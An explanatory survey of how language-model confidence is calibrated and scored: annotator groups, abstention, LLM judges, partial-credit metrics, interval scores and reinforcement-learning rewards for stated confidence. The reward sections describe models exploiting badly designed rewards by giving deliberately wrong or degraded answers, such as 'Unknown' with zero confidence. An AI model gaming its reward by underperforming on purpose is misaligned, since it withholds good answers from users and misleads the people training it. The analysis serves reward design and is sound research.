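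Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, build such a model and form the groups in three ways. They cluster the written reasons annotators gave for their labels, sort annotations by a psychologist's list of ten universal values, or use demographic details such as age and ethnicity. The first two methods group annotations rather than people, so one person's annotations can fall into different groups on different items. The model adds a learned vector for the group to its representation of the text, and a penalty discourages mismatches between predictions and labels within each group.

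Calibration is measured by sorting each group's predictions into ten bins, plotting the observed frequency against the predicted probability and fitting a line. A slope of 1 and a bias of 0 are ideal, and a slope below 1 indicates overconfidence. The table gives the average slope and bias over groups.

| Dataset | Groups | Majority labels only | Separate output per group | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
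| Duties in everyday situations | Reasons | 0.56, 0.33 | 1.02, −0.02 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Everyday situations | Ten values | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.77, 0.13 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Chatbot safety | Demographic | 0.74, 0.09 | 0.93, 0.02 | 1.02, 0.02 |
| Image safety | Demographic | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.78, 0.04 | 1.06, 0.00 |

The comparison with majority labels exaggerates how much group information helps, because that baseline discards every dissenting annotation before training. A model trained on all annotations without group information would be a better control. The closest model to this gave each annotator a separate output and averaged them, but it was tested only on the two safety datasets. On chatbot safety, its slope was 1.11 and its bias was −0.03, already close to ideal.

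Another problem with groups based on reasons is that a reason is likely to reveal the label, since the annotator wrote it to justify that label. The method uses this same reason to choose the group at test time, whereas a deployed system would have to know which values apply before anyone had judged the text. Demographic groups avoid this problem, and with them the full method still separated labels better than majority training did (AUROC of 0.76 against 0.66 on chatbot safety). But people of the same age and ethnicity also disagree, so calibration within demographic groups leaves much disagreement unexplained.

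A model that is calibrated for one set of groups may also be badly calibrated for another. When Parappan and Henao trained a model on clusters of reasons and tested it on the ten values, it was well calibrated for values common in the data but badly calibrated for rare ones.

### Abstaining on disputed items

A system can use a predicted split to decide when to leave a label to a person. Khurana and colleagues train a second, small model to estimate how a crowd would vote, and compare its estimate with the main model's probabilities. If the two are far apart, the system abstains. For example, if the main model assigns "hateful" a probability of 95% and the second model estimates that 55% of the crowd would choose that label, the distance is 0.40 and a person should look at the comment.

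Distance alone isn't enough to decide when to abstain. If both estimates of the share are 55%, the distance is zero and the system would answer, even though no label has much support. Khurana and colleagues therefore add the entropy of the main model's probabilities to the distance. On 312 ChaosNLI items, with the ordinary method of abstaining when confidence is low, the system could answer only 8% of items while keeping accuracy at 90%. Using total variation distance plus entropy raised this to 36%.

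Differences in training data may be a simpler explanation for part of that gain. The crowd estimator had trained on other ChaosNLI items with 100 votes each, while the main model had seen only majority labels from older datasets. Abstaining whenever the estimator predicts a divided crowd might work as well, but the experiment doesn't include that baseline.

For hate speech, the crowd estimate came from models of individual annotators. The method did no better than ordinary confidence on the original test set, but it did better on three other hate speech datasets. On HateCheck, a set of test cases written to expose weaknesses in detectors, average accuracy over all levels of abstention rose from 57% to 73%. For each of these datasets, Khurana and colleagues chose the annotators whose models gave the best results, so a new user should expect smaller gains.

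### Predicting when a judge will agree with people

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, for example to decide which of two chatbot replies is better, and want to know when people would agree with the verdict. In 2025, Jung and colleagues proposed a method that sets a target, such as 90% agreement, and uses human-labelled examples to find a confidence threshold above which the judge meets that target. The method tests thresholds from strict to lenient and stops at the first one that fails.

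The search for a confidence threshold works well only if agreement rises with confidence. Suppose people agree with 95% of verdicts given with confidence above 0.9, 75% of those between 0.8 and 0.9, and 95% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. If each range has the same number of verdicts, the search fails at 0.8 and stops. The judge then abstains on all cases between 0.7 and 0.8, even though people agree with 95% of its verdicts there.

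*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces the judge's own confidence with a learned score. Training penalizes the score unless it ranks a verdict that people agreed with above one that they didn't by some margin. A wide margin is harder to achieve on the training pairs but makes the ranking more likely to hold on new ones, so the method adjusts the margin during training. In the paper's experiments across several datasets and judges, the learned score ranked verdicts more accurately and met the target agreement more often.

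A score of this kind only needs to rank well, since the human-labelled examples set the threshold. But however good the ranking, human disagreement limits how often a judge can agree with people. Suppose people split 95 to 5 on half of the pairs of replies and 60 to 40 on the other half. A judge that always picks the more popular reply agrees with a random person 77.5% of the time. To reach 90%, it has to abstain on at least five-sixths of the 60-to-40 pairs, so the guarantee covers mostly comparisons that people found easy.

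## Scoring answers that are partly correct

A judge's verdict on two replies either matches a person's choice or doesn't. Much of what language models write is harder to mark. A summary can include three of an article's four main points, and a biography can give the right birthplace and the wrong year. Graders therefore often use graded correctness, a score *s* from 0 to 1. With a rubric, which lists criteria for a good answer, *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) computes it as

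$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if not, and *w*ᵢ is the criterion's weight. The judging prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also allows half credit on a single criterion. Other scores measure how many words an answer shares with a reference text, or rescale a rating from 1 to 5.

### What a confidence of 0.5 means

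ECE needs only one change, which is to replace the accuracy of each bin with its mean score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend both ECE and the Brier score to graded correctness and treat confidence as the predicted degree of correctness. If an answer's score has mean μ and variance σ², the expected Brier score is

$$E[(c-s)^2] = (c-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

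so the best report is the expected score μ. If *s* can only be 0 or 1, μ is the probability of being correct and nothing has changed. With partial credit, the same confidence can describe two very different answers:

| | Certain half-mark | Even chance of full marks or none |
|---|---|---|
| Best confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Expected Brier score | 0 | 0.25 |
| Chance of scoring at least 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
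| Chance of scoring at least 0.8 | 0% | 50% |

At a confidence of 0.5, an answer with an even chance of being fully correct or wrong has a worse Brier score than one known to be half correct. This is only because its outcome varies, and no other confidence would improve its expected score. A user who sees "0.5" can't tell whether the answer needs completing or checking.

The variance of the scores also affects what counts as a good Brier score, because always forecasting the average score gets a Brier score equal to that variance. If essay scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, always forecasting 0.6 gets 0.04, so a model with a Brier score of 0.10 would be doing badly.

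*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) concludes that models can look well calibrated on whole answers while being poorly calibrated on the individual claims in them. Seven models wrote biographies and other long answers. GPT-4o split each answer into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results, and an answer's score was the share of its claims that were true. Errors were consistently larger for claims than for whole answers. When confidence was measured by agreement among samples, for example, Llama-3-8B's biographies had a Brier score of 0.178 for claims and 0.033 for answers, and an ECE of 0.100 for claims and 0.056 for answers.

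Scoring whole answers instead of individual claims can hide miscalibration when it is measured by ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel within an answer. If half the claims in each answer have a confidence of 0.9 and are true 80% of the time, while the other half have 0.5 and are true 60% of the time, ECE is 0.10 per claim, but the average confidence and average score per answer are both 0.7. A lower Brier score per answer than per claim, however, is not evidence of hidden miscalibration. If an answer has 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true and a confidence of 0.8, the Brier score is 0.16 per claim and 0.008 per answer, although calibration is perfect at both levels.

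If an overconfident model's confidence stays the same, a more lenient grader lowers its ECE, just as a wider tolerance does. Yang and colleagues document the same effect between models on right-or-wrong questions, where the differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67 across 40 comparisons of two models.

### Comparing whole distributions

One way to distinguish an answer certain to earn half marks from one equally likely to earn full marks or none is to give each possible score its own probability. The first answer has all its probability at 0.5, and the second has half at 0 and half at 1. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this method, and also treats the grade as a distribution because graders can disagree.

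Two methods estimate the model's distribution over scores. In self-evaluation, the model scores its own answer from 0 to 5 several times, and the probability of each score is the share of runs that gave it. In pairwise consistency, the model writes several more answers, and the similarity of each one to the original counts as one possible score. Like agreement among ratings, pairwise consistency measures whether the model repeats itself, not whether its answer is correct.

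To compare the two distributions, they compute a calibration error for every score and average the errors:

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_s P(s)\,E\bigl|P(s\mid h_s)-h_s\bigr|.$$

Here *h*ₛ is the model's confidence that an answer earns score *s*, *P*(*s*) is the share of all answers that earn it, and *P*(*s* | *h*ₛ) is the share that earn it among answers given that confidence. ECE-M ignores how far a predicted score is from the actual one, so the paper also reports the correlation between the expected score under the model's distribution and the expected score under the grader's.

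The table gives ECE-M and then the correlation, both averaged over five models. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI has questions with lists as answers, ELI5 has questions that need explanations in plain language, and CNNDM has news articles to summarize.

| Source of confidence | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 | CNNDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.282 / 0.007 | 0.274 / 0.109 | 0.296 / −0.119 | 0.772 / −0.075 |
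| Self-evaluation, true or false | 0.328 / 0.142 | 0.252 / 0.168 | 0.303 / 0.117 | 0.785 / 0.112 |
| Self-evaluation, 0 to 5 | 0.290 / 0.163 | 0.428 / 0.219 | 0.312 / 0.269 | 0.152 / 0.192 |
| Word overlap, averaged | 0.359 / 0.271 | 0.460 / 0.386 | 0.384 / 0.167 | 0.632 / 0.088 |
| Word overlap, full distribution | 0.288 / 0.271 | 0.384 / 0.386 | 0.271 / 0.167 | 0.571 / 0.088 |
| Similarity suited to the task, full distribution | 0.183 / 0.468 | 0.262 / 0.391 | 0.249 / 0.249 | 0.645 / 0.155 |

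The two word-overlap rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same similarities and differ only in whether the researchers average them. The correlation is necessarily identical, but keeping the distribution lowered ECE-M on all four datasets. It also made answers above a chosen score easier to identify. On ASQA, the F1 for identifying them rose from 0.05 to 0.34.

A useless method can get a low ECE-M. The probability of a long text is tiny, so the method in the top row puts nearly all its confidence on a score of zero, yet its ECE-M on ASQA is among the lower ones. This happens because a model that puts all its confidence on a score that never occurs has zero confidence in every other score, and each of those scores adds only *P*(*s*)² to the total. With five equally common scores, the total is 0.20. If 88% of answers earn the same score, the total is at least 0.77, which may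 be why the same method looks so much worse on news summaries.

GPT-4 graded the answers on three of the datasets, so the results there measure calibration to GPT-4's grades. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-3.5-turbo had the highest average score on ASQA, at 0.73, and the lowest correlation of the five, at 0.31.

### Ranking answers without a cutoff

A more common alternative to using graded scores directly is to pick a cutoff and count every answer above it as correct. However, the choice of cutoff can change which confidence signal performs best. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, scored GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to trivia questions with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference, and computed the AUROC of six signals at many cutoffs. The negative log-likelihood of the answer looked worse than the other signals at cutoffs below 0.2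 and was the best above 0.8. The researchers found no principled way to choose between these cutoffs. The cutoff also matters for the pair of answers in the earlier table, where the half-mark answer is the safer choice at 0.4 but is counted as wrong at 0.8.

Their alternative, rank-calibration, asks only that higher uncertainty go with lower expected quality. Let *U* be the uncertainty of a random answer, *U*′ that of another, and reg(*u*) the mean score of answers with uncertainty *u*. The rank-calibration error is

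$$\text{RCE} = E_U\Bigl|\,P_{U'}\bigl(\text{reg}(U')\ge \text{reg}(U)\bigr)-P_{U'}\bigl(U'\le U\bigr)\Bigr|.$$

If an answer is among the 10% with the least uncertainty, its expected score should be in the top 10%. To estimate the rank-calibration error (RCE), sort the answers by uncertainty, split them into equal groups, and compare each group's rank by certainty with its rank by mean score. Suppose five groups, from least to most uncertain, have mean scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The 0.6 group is second by certainty but third by score, and the 0.7 group is the reverse. Each is off by one place out of a possible four, a gap of 0.25. The other groups are in the right place, so the RCE is (0.25 + 0.25)/5 = 0.10.

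In theory a continuous signal that is unrelated to quality has an RCE of 0.5. In practice, noise puts its groups in random order, and with 20 groups the expected estimate is about 0.35. That makes some of the results for Llama-2-7b-chat look poor indeed (ROUGE-L scores, sampling temperature 1):

| Uncertainty signal | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of the answer | 0.211 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
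| Semantic entropy (spread over meanings) | 0.069 | 0.210 | 0.051 |
| Degree (average dissimilarity of samples) | 0.035 | 0.179 | 0.027 |
| Eccentricity (another measure of sample diversity) | 0.227 | 0.304 | 0.204 |

Removing the cutoff eliminates one arbitrary choice, but the ranking of signals still depends on the data. No signal is best on all three datasets, even though all three consist of short factual questions.

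Rank-calibration also ignores how far apart the scores are and whether confidence matches them. Groups with mean scores of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 have an RCE of zero, just like groups with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, although only the latter would help in deciding what to check. A model can also have perfect rank-calibration while assigning 0.9 confidence to answers that average 0.4. Huang, Li and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong answers, RCE and ECE can take any pair of values greater than 0 and up to 0.5, so neither can replace the other.

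They say that neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can improve rank-calibration, because both preserve order. This is true of Platt scaling with a positive slope, but isotonic regression merges groups that are out of order. In the example above, it would combine the 0.6 and 0.7 groups into one with a mean of 0.65, bringing the RCE on those data to zero. They instead use histogram binning, which replaces each signal value with the mean score of its bin. On GPT-3.5-turbo's trivia answers, scored with another overlap measure, binning lowered the RCE of semantic entropy from 0.209 to 0.047.

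Rank correlation between confidence and the score is a simpler test of the same property. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) used it on translation, summarization and question answering in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*. They argue that a low probability for the top output can mean that the model has several good outputs to choose from, so they measure how probability is spread over 100 candidates. With BART, a small language model, their measure had a correlation of 0.648 on German-to-English translation, compared with 0.028 for the average token probability. With Flan-T5, their measure did worse than the average token probability, at 0.190 compared with 0.370. They report only absolute values, so readers can't tell whether either measure ever gave higher confidence to worse answers. They also write that the field still needs a proper calibration measure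 for continuous outcomes.

### Confidence as expected usefulness

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, start instead from what the user wants. They assume a similarity measure *S*(*y*′, *y*) that gives the value of answer *y*′ when the true answer is *y*. The model should give the answer with the highest expected value under its own beliefs, and that value serves as its confidence:

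$$c = \max_{y'} E_{y\sim \text{model}}\bigl[S(y',y)\bigr].$$

Suppose a model is asked where a writer was born, and its sampled answers are London 40% of the time, Camden 35% and Leeds 25%. Camden is part of London, so either answer scores 0.8 when the other is the reference. "London" has an expected score of 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.68, "Camden" has 0.67 and "Leeds" has 0.25. The model should answer "London" with a confidence of 0.68, whereas counting only identical answers would give 0.40.

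Several earlier methods are special cases of this formula. With exact match as the similarity, it returns the most common answer and that answer's share of the samples. With a tolerance, it returns the centre of the densest window. Wang and Holmes measure calibration by grouping answers with the same expected value and comparing that value with the average the answers achieve against the references. This method needs no cutoff, and it ignores differences that the similarity measure ignores, such as a model's habit of writing longer answers than the references.

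This approach gives a good account of when the ambiguity of "0.5" matters. If *S* measures usefulness, a guaranteed half-mark and an even chance of full marks or none are equally useful on average, so a user who cares only about the average does not need to tell them apart. For a user who can do nothing with half an answer, *S* is the wrong similarity measure. Under a measure that gives no credit below 0.8, the confidence becomes 0 for the guaranteed half-mark and stays at 0.5 for the even chance of full marks. The approach's weakness is that few people have checked whether a rubric's half-mark is worth half as much as full marks to anyone.

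### Distance between ordinal labels

Ordinal labels, such as ratings from 1 to 5, come with a natural similarity measure, because 4 is nearer to 5 than 1 is. Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, ask a model for the probability *C*ᵢ that each label *i* is correct. If *E* is the label with the highest probability, the adjusted confidence is

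$$c = \frac{\sum_i C_i\,W(i,E)}{\sum_i C_i}, \qquad W(i,E)=\frac{1}{1+|i-E|}.$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose the model gives 60% to a rating of 4. If the other 40% is on 5, the adjusted confidence is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. If that 40% is on 1 instead, the adjusted confidence is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7.

The adjusted confidence is the expected score when an answer one step away earns half a mark, two steps away a third, and so on. But Bodhwani and colleagues test it against exact correctness, for which the right confidence would be 0.6 in both cases. When the probabilities sum to 1, the adjustment can only raise the confidence above 0.6.

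They still say it reduces overconfidence, and the denominator probably explains why. The model judges each label separately, so its probabilities needn't sum to 1. If it gives the five labels 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, the formula turns 0.9 into 0.68. Dividing 0.9 by the sum of the five probabilities, without distance weights, would give 0.41. Without a test of division alone, the benefit of the weights is unknown.

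The results on their private set of rated conversations are mixed:

| Method | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence, after reflection | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.687 |
| A probability for every label | 0.169 | 0.138 | 0.591 |
| The same, after reflection | 0.301 | 0.256 | 0.697 |
| The same, with reflection and distance weights | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.740 |

The adjusted confidence ranked answers best, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was more than twice that of a single stated number. On a public dataset of rated chatbot replies, the full method did best on average. A fairer test would score the adjusted confidence against the graded correctness it estimates.

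### Rewarding calibration during training

All these methods take the model as it is. Reinforcement learning can instead train a model to state better confidences, by sampling answers and making the ones with high rewards more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence *q*, and reward it with

$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability *p*, the best confidence is *q* = *p*, which earns an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

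The model was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the relevant paragraphs were removed so that the model would often be unsure. The table includes averages over six other datasets. The classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were correct.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE |
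|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy and removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA. The classifier did almost as well, but it requires running two large models.

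Some proper scores don't work in this role. With a log penalty, an answer that is right half the time gets an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero gets about 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards encourage deliberately wrong answers. The Brier penalty avoids this problem up to a weight of 1. At a weight of 2, an answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer does better.

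Their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B largely agree. The table shows accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

| Reward | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% / 43% / 21% | 53% / 39% / 42% |
| Minus Brier penalty, weight 1 | 63% / 42% / 20% | 51% / 38% / 40% |
| Minus Brier penalty, weight 2 | 53% / 23% / 10% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Minus log penalty, weight 1 | 20% / 6% / 2% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

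Under the unsafe rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But on another maths dataset, a weight of 2 barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model got right a third of the time. Models trained with a bad incentive don't always learn to exploit it.

### What the same reward does with partial credit

Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work. The algebra is short enough to do here, though it gives only the incentive and says nothing about how strongly a real model would respond. Put the graded score *s* in place of *y*. For an answer with mean score μ and variance σ², the expected reward is

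$$E\bigl[s-(q-s)^2\bigr] = \mu-\sigma^2-(q-\mu)^2.$$

The best confidence is still the expected score, μ, and it gives an expected reward of μ − σ², where σ² is the variance of the score. With right-or-wrong answers the variance is μ(1 − μ), so the expected reward is μ². With partial credit, the variance no longer depends on the mean alone, and the worse answer can have the higher expected reward. An answer certain to get half marks has an expected reward of 0.50. An answer with a 60% chance of full marks and a 40% chance of none has a higher expected score, but its expected reward is only 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. Its chance of full marks would have to exceed 71% for its expected reward to be higher than that of the half-mark answer.

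On a medical question, for example, a model might have to choose between a list of general advice that reliably meets half of the rubric and a specific diagnosis that is either right or wrong. Training with this reward would push the model toward the general advice.

The problem is worse for answers that are probably wrong. An answer with a 20% chance of full marks, and otherwise none, gets a reward of 0.04. If the model leaves something out, so that the answer scores 0.6 when it is right and still zero when it is wrong, the mean falls to 0.12 and the variance to 0.058, and the reward rises to 0.062. The model gets a higher reward by making its answer worse, which is a milder form of the trick in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

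The problem shrinks when a score is the average of many independent parts. With ten equally weighted criteria, each met with a probability of 0.6, the variance is 0.024 and the reward is 0.576, close to the mean of 0.6. The problem grows if the grader is erratic, because noise in the marks adds to the variance. The reward then favours answers that graders mark consistently over answers they mark highly.

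### Possible repairs

A smaller weight on the Brier penalty is the easiest change. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains models that use tools, tried a weight of one third for a different reason, to make sure that correct answers earn more than wrong ones. With a weight λ, the expected reward for a graded answer is μ − λσ², so at one third the 60% gamble earns 0.52 and beats the half-mark. A certain 0.55 would still beat the gamble, so the bias toward safe answers is smaller but not gone. Spoiling an answer stops paying once λ is at most one half, because

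$$\mu-\lambda\sigma^2 = E[s-\lambda s^2]+\lambda\mu^2,$$

and neither term can then rise when an answer loses marks. The limit of 1 that protects right-or-wrong questions is therefore too high for partial credit.

A better repair comes from deriving the reward differently. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains correctness minus the Brier penalty by averaging over users with different tolerances for risk, and Tan and colleagues prove that weighted averages of this kind never favour a deliberately wrong answer. Suppose a user wants an answer only if the confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and values it at 1 − *t* if it is right and −*t* if it is wrong. Averaging this value over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward.

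For a graded answer, the natural value is *s* − *t*. The same averaging then gives

$$2\int_0^q (s-t)\,dt = 2qs-q^2 = s^2-(q-s)^2.$$

With right-or-wrong answers, *s*² equals *s*, so the two versions agree. With partial credit, the expected value of this version is highest at *q* = μ, where it equals μ². This maximum depends only on the mean, so the better answer always has the higher expected reward, and unbiased noise in the marks cancels out. As with the binary reward, a model that states zero confidence gains nothing from a good answer. Adding a bonus proportional to *s* would fix that without changing how answers rank, since the total would still rise with μ.

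The table gives the best expected reward for each kind of answer.

| Reward | Certain zero | Certain half-mark | 60% chance of full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* − (*q* − *s*)² | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| *s* − ⅓(*q* − *s*)² | 0 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| *s*² − (*q* − *s*)² | 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| *s* + *s* ln *q* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *q*) | 0 | −0.19 | −0.07 |

The log penalty in the bottom row has the opposite bias from the Brier penalty. It penalizes an answer that earns a half-mark even when the model is certain it will, because ln 0.5 is −0.69 whatever the variance. This matters for *LoVeC* (2025), which trains models to attach a confidence to each statement in a long answer and rewards them with a log score against factuality marks from 0 to 10. On its own, that reward is as high for a statement that is certainly false as for one that is certainly true. *LoVeC* also rewards informativeness and format,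 which should reduce the problem.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, put the threshold in the prompt and let the model answer or abstain. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers from 68% to 81%, short of the 90% requested. Their experiments used right-or-wrong questions, but a reward of *s* − *t* for answering and 0 for abstaining would extend the method to partial credit. The model would then answer when its expected score exceeds *t*. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) also reports better calibration on two collections of exam questions with a threshold-based reward than with Damani and colleagues' reward.

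Developers can also avoid the conflict by using separate rewards for the answer and the confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) splits long answers into claims that are true or false, trains the model's confidence in them, and only then trains the model to make more true claims. During that last stage, the tokens that state and explain the confidence don't affect the update, so the model gets no reward for making its answers more predictable. But the confidence can become outdated. If the last stage raised the share of true claims from 60% to 75% and the stated confidence stayed at 0.6, the model would be underconfident by 15 percentage points.

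## Intervals and distributions in place of one confidence number

All the methods so far attach a single confidence to each answer. For a numeric answer with a tolerance, that confidence is the probability that the true rating lies within a fixed distance of the answer, such as within 10 points of 58. A model can instead start from a fixed probability, such as 90%, and give an interval wide enough to contain the true rating with that probability.

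For the model in the running example, whose errors have a standard deviation of 15, the answer to the tolerance question is 50%, and the answer to the interval question is about 25 points either side, or 33 to 83. Both answers describe the same belief. An interval requires choosing a probability instead of ε. Intervals are most useful when the quantities being estimated vary so much in size that no single tolerance suits them all.

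### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals, so a calibrated model's 90% intervals have a coverage of 90%. Like ECE, coverage can easily be on target even when the intervals are uninformative. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that answers "0 to 100" for nine texts out of ten and gives an interval that is sure to miss for the tenth has exactly 90% coverage.

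Winkler's interval score also takes the width into account. For an interval from *l* to *u* with a stated probability of 1 − α, and a true value *y*, it is

$$S_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\; y-u,\; 0).$$

Lower is better. The score charges for the width and adds a penalty proportional to the distance by which the interval misses. For 90% intervals, α is 0.1 and each point of distance costs 20. Suppose the true rating is 62:

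| Interval | Width | Missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 65 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 to 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 50 to 60 | 10 | 2 | 50 |

The interval from 50 to 60 misses the true value by two points and scores worse than an interval four times as wide that contains it.

The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising the upper bound by one point adds 1 to the width, but saves 20 whenever the truth lies above it. That is worth doing as long as the truth has more than a 1-in-20 chance of being higher. The best upper bound is therefore the 95th percentile of the model's belief, and by the same argument the best lower bound is the 5th. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 15, the expected scores are:

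| Interval | Coverage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the right width (±12) | 59% | 94 |
| Right width (±25) | 90% | 62 |
| Twice the right width (±49) | 99.9% | 99 |

Halving the width and doubling it do about equal damage, though coverage alone would make the widest interval look safest.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A model could go further and state its whole distribution, which answers the tolerance question for every ε at once. The usual score for this is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) gives it as

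$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(t) - \mathbf{1}[y\le t]\bigr)^2\,dt,$$

where *F*(*t*) is the forecast probability that the true value is at most *t*.

This is the Brier score added up over every threshold. For any one value of *t*, "Is the truth at most *t*?" has a yes-or-no answer, *F*(*t*) is the confidence in yes, and the expression inside the integral is the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome. Suppose a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the human rating is 4:

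| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance that the rating is at most this | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The CRPS is the sum of the bottom row, 0.60. For a forecast with no spread, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it would have been 1 if the model had put all its probability on 3, and 3 if the model had put it all on 1.

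Treating the ratings as unrelated labels would ignore how far apart they are. An ordinary Brier score summed over the five labels would be 2 whether the model was wrongly certain of 3 or wrongly certain of 1. For this reason, *GPU Forecasters* (2026) tries both scores as rewards when training a model to predict which of eight ordered bins a program's speedup will fall into.

The CRPS also ties in with the interval score. If a model stated an interval for every possible level, all from the same distribution, then

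$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \alpha\,S_\alpha\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, researchers ask for a few quantiles and approximate the integral. But *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of time series forecasting, asks language models only for the median, because requests for many quantiles lengthened the output and caused formatting errors that persisted after retries.

### Scoring on a log scale

When one question asks for a percentage and another for a national population, scores in raw units depend almost entirely on the population question. Taking logarithms of the bounds and the true value before computing the score fixes this. The width then measures the ratio between the bounds, so an interval from 1,000 to 2,000 is as wide as one from 1 million to 2 million. With base-10 logarithms, a 90% interval from 10³ to 10⁵ has a width of 2. If the true value is 10⁶, the interval misses by 1 and scores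 2 + 20 × 1 = 22.

Taking logarithms keeps values in order, so the 95th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 95th percentile, and the honest report stays the same. But it rules out answers that are zero or negative, and it gives mistaking 0.1 for 0.4 the same penalty as mistaking 100 for 400. Whether those errors are equally bad depends on what the numbers are for.

### Intervals that don't widen

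*LLMs are Overconfident* applies these scores to FermiEval, a benchmark of Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, with 500 questions for fitting corrections and 500 for testing. Three small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave intervals as powers of ten. Their 99% intervals contained the recorded answer only about 65% of the time.

The models also hardly responded to the confidence level requested. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Claude Haiku 3 had the reverse problem on the age-at-death questions, where its confidence stayed the same whatever the tolerance. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) had already found no correlation between the requested confidence and the length of the interval. Asking a model to review and improve its own intervals made them worse.

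When GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals missed the answer, they must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Their average score was 237.6, and at the 99% level each order of magnitude of error adds 200 to the score. The three-order estimate allows a few orders of magnitude for the intervals' width. A few very large errors could account for much of this average miss, since the benchmark accepts answers from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

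The paper explains the flat coverage with what it calls a perception tunnel. Each time the model answers, it behaves as if it could see only a random slice of its own belief, containing a share β of the probability, and mistook the slice for the whole. If the full belief is calibrated, the coverage of an interval at level 1 − α is

$$\text{coverage} = \beta(1-\alpha).$$

With β = 0.65, this predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, close to GPT-4o-mini's results. Coverage can never exceed 65%, however high the requested level.

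The theory predicts that the lower bound of a 99% interval will vary from run to run between the bottom of the model's belief and about its 35th percentile, because the slice moves at random. This would be easy to check. The paper also proves that, if the theory holds, asking many times and taking a low percentile of the lower bounds and a high percentile of the upper bounds recovers the right interval, but it does not test this remedy. Pooling answers this way wouldn't help a model that makes the same mistake in every run, such as misremembering a physical constant, and the misses are large enough that some of them probably come from such mistakes.

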